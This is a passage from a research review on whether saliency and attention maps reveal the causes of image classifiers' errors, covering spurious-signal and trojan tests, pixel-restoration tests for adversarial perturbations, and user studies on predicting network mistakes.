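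The team used X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs, and added a signal (a tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background) to the training images of one class. It counted a network as reliant on a signal if adding it made the network assign more than 85% of images from other classes to that class, and as sound if the figure was below 10% for every signal and class.

The most informative comparison is between maps from the two kinds of network for images that contain the tag. The scores below measure how closely each map matches an ideal map that marks only the tag, with 1 being a perfect match.

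| Images | Kind of map | Network relies on the tag | Network does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hands | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 |
| Hands | Guided backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 |
| Knees | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 |
| Knees | Guided backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 |
| Dogs | Guided backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 |

The maps resembled the tag even when the network didn't use it. For the dogs, the sound network's gradient map resembled the tag slightly more than the reliant network's did. A map that highlights the tag is therefore poor evidence that the network depends on it. The absolute scores are hard to interpret because blank areas shared by two pictures also raise this measure of visual similarity, but that affects both columns.

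Li and colleagues found fewer false alarms in a similar test. They pasted objects into pictures of scenes and trained one network to name the object and another to name the scene. The object should hardly matter for naming the scene, so they checked how often the scene network's maps gave the object's area more weight than the same area in a picture without the object. Random maps would do this half the time. Gradient maps did it in less than 1% of pictures, and Grad-CAM did it in 9% on ResNet-50 and about 20% on VGG-16.

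The two studies measure different things, so both results may be right. A map can give an area less weight than before and still show the outline of what is in it. Li and colleagues warn that rankings from pasted objects may not hold for other data, and they found that the rankings changed with the training settings.

A blurred background was much harder to find than a tag. Every method Adebayo and colleagues tested was poor at detecting the blur, even when the researchers knew it was there.

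They also compared the two kinds of network on images without any signal, which may be the only images a user has. They conclude that users would not notice the defect from the maps. Their scores for gradient maps support this only indirectly. The similarity between the two networks' maps was 0.32 to 0.42, which is mostly weak on the researchers' own scale, so the maps did differ. But the maps of two sound networks might differ just as much, and a user could not tell from the difference what was wrong. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) uses another measure of whether explanation methods can reveal such defects, and concludes more optimistically that some may detect unknown signals. However, someone with only one network has no sound copy to compare it with.

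The team also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, how likely they were to recommend a dog classifier, on a scale from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Those who received no warning about spurious signals gave networks that relied on such signals a median rating of 3 with SmoothGrad maps, which average gradients over noisy copies of an image, and 4 with no explanation. They gave sound networks a median of 4 in both cases. The maps seem to have made people a little more cautious, but did not lead them to reject the defective networks.

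A warning didn't help the people who used maps, whose median stayed at 3. The median fell to 2 only for people who used TCAV, which tests whether a network responds to a concept the user names. TCAV can only confirm a suspicion the user already has about the tag.

### When the cause is not in the picture

An error can also come from something the image lacks. *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025) describes a network trained on pictures of sheep with a red square in one corner. The network learned to recognise sheep by the square and often labelled sheep without it "cow". Grad-CAM could not mark the square in a misclassified picture because the square wasn't there. The paper proposes a method that looks for the training image that most influenced the answer and maps the pixels that mattered in that image. In this case, the method marked the red square in the training image.

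Attention maps have a similar limit with trojans. A good map can show that the smiley face caused the "bullfrog" label, but not that the network learned this link from altered training labels. A reader who looked for something frog-like in the smiley face might well find it, but that resemblance would not be why the network gave the label.

Newer work on spurious signals partly avoids such maps. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) studies networks that process a picture as a set of patches. It discards patches to see which ones strongly affect the prediction. One reason it gives for a different approach is that Grad-CAM sometimes marks irrelevant regions.

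### Putting the clean pixels back

Most perturbed images have no patch or trigger, because the attack changes nearly every pixel. Casper and colleagues also planted triggers that alter the whole picture, such as a jaguar-skin style. They tested the maps only on patches, which, unlike a style, have an outline to compare with a map.

A restoration test can still check whether the map found the pixels that mattered most. Let $x$ be the clean image, $x'$ the attacked one and $H$ the set of highlighted pixels. The experimenter builds a third image:

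$$\hat{x}_i = \begin{cases} x_i & \text{if } i \in H \\ x'_i & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If the network correctly labels $\hat{x}$, the image with the highlighted pixels $H$ restored, then the perturbation outside $H$ is not enough to cause the error. As a control, the experimenter restores the same number of pixels chosen at random. The map has located pixels that matter to the error only if restoring the highlighted pixels is clearly better at correcting the label than restoring the random ones.

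The invented linear scorer shows how a perfectly good map can fail this test. The attack raised the wrong label's logit by 5.9, with every input contributing the same amount. Suppose that the true label led by 3 before the attack, so that the wrong label leads by 2.9 after it. Restoring a fraction $q$ of the inputs leaves a shift of

$$(1-q)\,\epsilon m n = (1-q) \times 5.9$$

If a map highlights 20% of the picture, restoring that part cuts the shift to 4.7, which is still greater than 3, so the picture stays misclassified. Restoring any other 20%, even one chosen at random, would give the same result, so no map could do better. The correct label returns only after the experimenter has restored about half of the picture.

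Real networks don't weight every input equally, so suppose instead that the scorer's weights follow a normal distribution with the same mean absolute size. The 20% of inputs with the largest weights account for 44% of the shift. Restoring them leaves a shift of 3.3, compared with 4.7 for a random 20%. The map now does clearly better than chance, but the label is still wrong, so a study should report the logits as well as the labels. Restoring about 23% would bring back the correct label.

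Even an accurate map of the weights might not show a reader where to look. If the large weights are scattered across the picture, the map looks like static. Smoothing it into a few bright regions would make it easier to read but less accurate.

In a deep network, the combined effect of the altered pixels is not simply the sum of their separate effects. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting and Boosting Adversarial Transferability* (2020) measures the difference for pairs of pixels. Restoring one region could therefore undo more or less than its share of the attack, and only running the network can show how much.

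*Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026) warns that the results of tests of this general kind depend on how finely they divide the image, what replaces the removed pixels, and whether they score the predicted label or the true one. Here the clean image supplies the replacement pixels, and a study can report scores for both labels and for regions of several sizes. Scattered random pixels are a fair control for a gradient map, but for a smooth Grad-CAM region, a region of the same shape elsewhere in the image would be fairer. A fixed region in the centre would also be a good control, since photographers tend to put the object there.

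### How close published tests have come

No published run of this test with both clean values and a random control was found for perturbations that cover the whole image. Lin and colleagues' recovering rate uses clean values, but for triggers with a definite location in the image. Xu and colleagues also returned parts of a perturbed image to their clean values, but they went through the squares of a grid instead of using a map to choose them. Gu and Tresp came closer to this test by using maps to choose the pixels and comparing several methods.

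*Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation* (2017) describes a method that searches for a mask that hides as little of an image as possible while lowering the score of the network's label. When the masks were applied to 5,000 perturbed images, they restored the network's original label 40.64% of the time, and that label was always among the network's top five.

This suggests that hiding part of a perturbed image can often undo the error. However, a mask doesn't restore the clean pixels, and faint perturbations are often easy to disrupt. Hiding a different part of the same size might have worked nearly as well, and without that comparison the 40.64% is weak evidence that the mask's location mattered.

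*Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs* (2024) uses an attack that changes every pixel by a single brightness step, which keeps the test pictures close to ordinary photographs. It judges a map by how quickly the probability of the true label reaches zero or one. But this tests whether the map found the pixels behind the original decision, and an explanation of an error also has to account for the wrong label.

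Other researchers have confined the attack instead of undoing it. *CAMERAS* (2021) reports that an attack restricted to the regions its maps mark fools the network as often as an unrestricted one, with changes of up to 12/255. In Xu and colleagues' example, however, a confined attack needed much larger changes. Neither result shows where the unrestricted attack had its effect, because a confined attack is a new attack and the original may have worked through other regions.

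*Interpreting Attributions and Interactions of Adversarial Attacks* (2021) measures the importance of each image region without using a saliency map. It reruns the attack many times, each time allowing changes only in some regions, and records how large the perturbation has to be. It then divides the total reduction in size among the regions according to each one's average contribution. This could provide a standard for judging saliency maps, although it shows where changes allow an attack to succeed with a smaller perturbation, not what one particular perturbation did.

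### Which errors have a location

For a patch, a trigger or a few altered pixels, a location can explain the error because it shows what in the picture caused it. Anyone with the clean image can check this explanation. Vargas and Su found that the position itself matters in few-pixel attacks. Attention maps often highlight these places, but not reliably enough to skip the check.

Attacks that change every pixel differ in how concentrated their effect is. Some put most of their strength into a few regions, and a map might pass the restoration test for those. A map is least likely to pass when the attack moves every pixel by the same amount, as in the panda example. Xu and colleagues also found that the strength of such an attack in a square predicted the square's effect on the logits less well than it did for sparser attacks. If restoring any large enough part of the image would bring back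 the original label, naming one part as the cause would be misleading. The explanation would have to describe the pattern of the perturbation and the network's sensitivity to it.

Natural adversarial images have no clean version, so nobody can run the restoration test on them. The closest substitute is to edit out the suspected object or find a photograph of it alone, as Li and colleagues did with the riderless motorbike. Such a photograph differs from the original image in many other ways, so a convincing case needs several.

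## Whether the maps help people foresee a network's errors

Researchers can also judge an attention map by testing whether people who see it predict the network's answers better than people who don't. This test doesn't require a clean version of the image, so they can use it on natural adversarial images. It also measures how well people interpret the map.

### Predicting labels for natural adversarial images

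In *Explainable AI for Natural Adversarial Images*, Folke, Li and colleagues (2021) showed 160 people 89 photographs, with two possible labels for each, and asked which label a ResNet-50 had chosen. The network had mislabelled 30 photographs from ImageNet-A and 29 ordinary ones, and had labelled the other 30 correctly. One option was always the true label. The other was the network's answer if it was wrong, or the label it most often confused with the true one if it was right.

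Forty people saw only the photograph. Three other groups of 40 also saw attention maps, example images or both. The team chose the explanations by a method called Bayesian teaching, which simulates a learner and picks examples that would lead this learner to the network's answer:

$$P_{\text{teacher}}(D \mid c, x) \propto P_{\text{learner}}(c \mid D, x)$$

Here $x$ is the photograph, $c$ the network's label and $D$ a set of four training images, two for each option. The simulated learner was a modified ResNet-50, and the team kept a set if it gave the learner a probability above 80% of choosing the network's label. The team made the maps from random masks, much as in RISE.

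The paper reports the results as coefficients of a logistic regression. Converted to probabilities for a typical participant and label, they give these rates of correct prediction:

| Explanation | Natural adversarial images | Ordinary errors | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 26% | 27% | 97% |
| Maps | 49% | 44% | 95% |
| Examples | 35% | 32% | 88% |
| Maps and examples | 47% | 39% | 88% |

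Without an explanation, people expected the true label for about three-quarters of the errors. Folke and colleagues conclude that people tend to assume the network sees what they see. In *When will AI misclassify?*, untrained people foresaw many such errors, but Folke and colleagues always included the true label as one of the two options, which probably made the network's wrong label harder to choose.

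Maps and examples each helped people catch errors, and maps helped more. The paper describes the benefit of maps on adversarial images as about four times that of examples, but its coefficients (1.01 for maps and 0.46 for examples) show a benefit only about twice as large. People given both did slightly worse on errors than people given maps alone.

People could partly distinguish the network's errors from its correct answers. Their 49% score on the errors is close to chance with two options, but they missed only about 5% of the correct answers, and guessing at the same rate would have made them miss nearly half. The maps slightly lowered accuracy when the network was right, so at these rates they would improve predictions overall only if more than about one image in ten was an adversarial error.

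### A larger study of ordinary errors

The same group ran a larger experiment with ordinary ImageNet photographs, none chosen as adversarial. In *Mitigating belief projection in explainable artificial intelligence via Bayesian Teaching*, Yang, Vong and colleagues (2021) analysed the answers of 631 people, who each saw 150 photographs, 100 of which the network had mislabelled.

People who received maps and helpful examples correctly predicted 44.0% of the network's errors, against 32.5% for people with no explanation. They were less accurate when the network was right, at 78.9% against 85.3%. Overall accuracy rose from 49.8% to 55.0% only because two-thirds of the network's answers were wrong. If these rates held for other networks, the maps and examples would make predictions worse for any network that is wrong on fewer than about 36% of images.

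The design also let the team measure the effects of maps and examples separately. Maps made people more likely to predict an error, whether or not there was one. Helpful examples mainly improved people's predictions of the network's correct answers, especially for unfamiliar categories.

Without maps, people were worst at predicting the network's errors on categories they knew well, presumably because they found those pictures easy and expected the network to find them easy too. Maps weakened this tendency. In one example, the network labelled a barn "flagpole", and the map highlighted the weathervane on the barn more than the building itself. To someone who knows what barns and flagpoles look like, that suggests a mistake.

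People find it hard to give up the assumption that the network should agree with them. In *Explainable AI for medical imaging*, a 2021 study of Bayesian teaching for diagnosing collapsed lungs, participants decided whether to certify the system mostly by whether they agreed with its diagnosis, though this result comes from only six people.

### Judging a label that is already known

People who see a map of the network's answer usually have the answer too, and want to know whether it is right. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen (2021), in *The effectiveness of feature attribution methods*, tested how well people can judge this, using both unaltered and perturbed images. They showed 320 people photographs, each with the label and confidence that a ResNet-34 had given it, and asked whether the label was correct. Half of the participants saw ImageNet photographs and half saw dogs of 120 breeds.

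A third of the images in each set were perturbed. The team used the multi-step attack with a budget of 16/255, four times the usual size, because saving the pictures as JPEG files undid most of the weaker attacks. The network's label was wrong on every perturbed image, so the correct response was always to reject it. The rates below are calculated from the published averages for all images and for unaltered ones.

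| Shown with the label and confidence | Wrong labels rejected, perturbed ImageNet | Wrong labels rejected, perturbed dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing more | 71% | 68% |
| Grad-CAM | 70% | 65% |
| Extremal Perturbation, a map of the pixels that best preserve the label's score | 75% | 59% |
| A map of the most noticeable object, made without the classifier | 72% | 67% |
| The three most similar training images with that label | 75% | 58% |

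Each figure is based on only about 300 answers, so differences of two or three points mean little. On ImageNet, Grad-CAM gave no detectable help. On the dogs, every explanation tended to make people accept the wrong label more often. The team thinks this happened because the maps usually marked a large part of the dog's body without singling out a feature that distinguishes the breeds.

Maps seemed to help more on unaltered ImageNet photographs. With the pictures weighted by how often each kind occurs, people judged the network's labels correctly about 85% of the time with only a confidence score and up to 89% with a map. Most of that gain came from accepting correct labels. Acceptance of correct, confident labels rose from 92% to 98% with Grad-CAM, but people became no better at rejecting wrong labels.

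The team also tested 11 machine-learning experts. Those who saw similar training images were right more often (77%) than those who saw Grad-CAM maps (68%), but with five or six people in each group, this result is only suggestive.

*HIVE* (Kim, Meister and colleagues, 2021) reports 19 studies with 50 people in each. The studies used photographs from ImageNet and photographs of birds, but no adversarial images. When shown Grad-CAM maps, people believed 70.8% of the network's correct ImageNet answers and 55.2% of its wrong ones. Kim and colleagues attribute the belief in wrong answers to confirmation bias. However, they had no comparison group without maps, so the result doesn't show that the maps caused people to believe the wrong answers.

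In the main task, people saw four maps of one picture, each for a different label, but not the labels' names. When the network was wrong about an ImageNet photograph, people found the map for the correct label 30.0% of the time, against 25% for guessing. They did somewhat better at finding the map for the label the network had chosen (35.6%). The difference was larger for birds, with 26.4% for the correct label and 53.6% for the network's. A map can therefore help people identify the network's answer without helping them judge whether it is right.

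*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) criticizes HIVE for asking people to give fine-grained ratings of vague qualities, because such ratings vary greatly from person to person. The criticism concerns HIVE's tests of another kind of explanation, and it barely applies to a choice between four maps.

Maps made people more suspicious in the prediction studies and, if anything, more trusting when they judged a label they already knew. The difference in task may explain this. Someone who already has the label "vulture" and sees the bird marked will probably take the map as confirmation, while someone who has to guess the label has nothing for the map to confirm and will notice if it marks something other than the bird.

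### What people learn for the next image

Foreseeing an error in the strict sense means predicting the network's answer before seeing any map of it. Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested this with 1,150 people and no adversarial images. People first studied photographs with the network's answers and maps, then predicted its answers to new photographs without maps. The researchers hid the maps at this stage because a map can give away the answer. They scored each kind of map after $K$ training images by comparing people who had trained with it, $\psi^{(K)}$, to people who had trained without maps, $\psi^{(0)}$:

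$$\text{Utility-}K = \frac{P\big(\psi^{(K)}(x) = f(x)\big)}{P\big(\psi^{(0)}(x) = f(x)\big)}$$

Here $f(x)$ is the network's answer, and a value above 1 means the maps helped. An overall score combines three rounds of training and testing. One control group trained with maps from a simple model of what draws the eye. These maps contain no information about the network.

| Training maps | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | ImageNet photographs, half mislabelled |
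|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 1.34 | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| SmoothGrad | 1.20 | 1.13 | 0.93 |
| Gradient | 1.06 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| Control | 0.95 | 1.02 | 0.94 |

The network that sorted huskies from wolves relied on the background, such as snow or grass. In the last round, people who had trained with Grad-CAM predicted 84.1% of its answers, compared with 62.9% for people who had trained without maps. On the ImageNet photographs, the figures were 54.1% with Grad-CAM and 58.8% without maps.

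Colin and colleagues conclude that how useful a map is depends on the task. The huskies are a favourable case because a single cause, which anyone can see and name, explains most of the answers. Errors on ImageNet have many causes, so a person who understood one error might learn nothing about the next. Fel, one of the study's lead researchers, draws a related lesson in his thesis, *Sparks of Explainability* (2024), that maps show which parts of an image a network uses but not what it detects there.

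A map that covers the right object is not necessarily more useful. Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen compared how well maps covered the labelled object with how accurately people judged whether the label was correct, and found correlations between −0.12 and 0.22. Kim and colleagues also found almost no relation.

### Information or an alarm

A map can help someone foresee an error by showing what the network used. Someone who sees the weathervane marked may infer that the network responded to a thin upright shape, and so expect "flagpole". A map can also help just by looking odd. A bright region beside the barn suggests an error even to someone who doesn't know what the network detected there.

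When the only choices are the true label and one wrong label, anyone who suspects that the network made an error can predict its answer by choosing the wrong label. A correct prediction therefore does not show that the person understood the error.

The two prediction studies contain some evidence about whether the maps made people expect more errors in general or gave them information about the actual error. Under a standard model of such judgements, a general expectation of more errors would raise the log-odds of predicting an error by the same amount whether the network was right or wrong. Information about the actual error would raise the log-odds more when the network was wrong.

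| Effect of maps on the log-odds of predicting an error | Network wrong | Network right |
|---|---|---|
| Folke and colleagues, natural adversarial images | +1.01 | +0.70 |
| Folke and colleagues, ordinary errors | +0.72 | +0.70 |
| Yang and colleagues, ordinary errors | +0.43 | +0.56 |

For ordinary errors, the maps seem to have made people more suspicious in general without making them better at telling errors from correct answers. The maps may have some additional benefit for natural adversarial images, but the difference of 0.31 is small compared with the uncertainty in the coefficients. Folke and colleagues suggest that maps help more with adversarial images because the network tends to attend to strange features in them. That would make people's suspicion more accurate, but they still might not know what the strange feature was.

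In the husky result, by contrast, people made their predictions without seeing a map, so an odd-looking map could not have warned them about a particular picture. They must have learned something about how the network worked that people did not learn from the control maps. This is good evidence that people can learn from maps why a network makes errors when the cause is simple and visible.

An experiment could separate the two kinds of help by showing one group the real map, a second group a map that the same network produced for a different photograph, and a third group no map. The maps from other photographs would have to cover about as much of the main object as the real ones, since a map that misses the object would look odder and make people more suspicious. The network should be right on half of the pictures, and people should choose between the true label and several plausible wrong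 ones.

If the maps only make people more suspicious of the network, people should predict about as many errors with borrowed maps as with real ones, including on pictures the network labelled correctly. If people learn something about the specific error from the maps, those with real maps should more often pick the wrong label the network gave. A fourth group could see the map for another label of the same photograph. If this group did just as well, the useful information would be about the photograph in general rather than the network's reason for the error.

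Nguyen, Kim and Nguyen used a map of the most noticeable object in the image, which is similar to a borrowed map because it does not depend on the classifier. People did about as well with it as with Grad-CAM. But they were judging a label they already knew, so the result does not show whether real maps would help them choose which wrong label the network gave.

### When the reader cannot see the feature

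When a network responds to a non-robust feature, even a faithful map can lead the reader to blame something visible in the marked region. Suppose an attacker perturbs a photograph of a sheepdog so that a network labels it "mop", and the map marks the dog's shaggy fur. A reader who blames the fur may then wrongly expect the network to make the same error on photographs of other shaggy dogs.

The reader would then expect the network to label other shaggy dogs "mop", though it may label them correctly, and would fail to expect that label for a short-haired dog with a similar perturbation. They might have admitted that they did not know the cause if they had not seen the map, which gives them a plausible rule that nothing in the picture contradicts.

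Attention maps can also fail to reveal errors on adversarial images. In Kotyan and Vargas's examples, an attack on every pixel changed the label, but the Grad-CAM map for the predicted label stayed on roughly the same region. If the map still covers the dog in a photo, for example, it gives the reader no reason to suspect that the label is wrong.

The results for perturbed dog images fit this account, since people with maps accepted more wrong labels. But most people also know too little about dog breeds to recognise a wrong label, so the results don't establish the account. On perturbed ImageNet photographs, where people know most of the objects, the maps did no clear harm.

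Researchers could test the account directly by showing people a map and asking them to write down what they think the network responded to. They could then make new pictures that contain the named feature without the perturbation, and others that contain the perturbation without the named feature. For natural adversarial images, they could add or remove the named object instead. If the network's answers depend on the named feature, the map has helped people find the cause. If they depend on the perturbation instead, the map has led people to a false explanation, even if it marked the right pixels.
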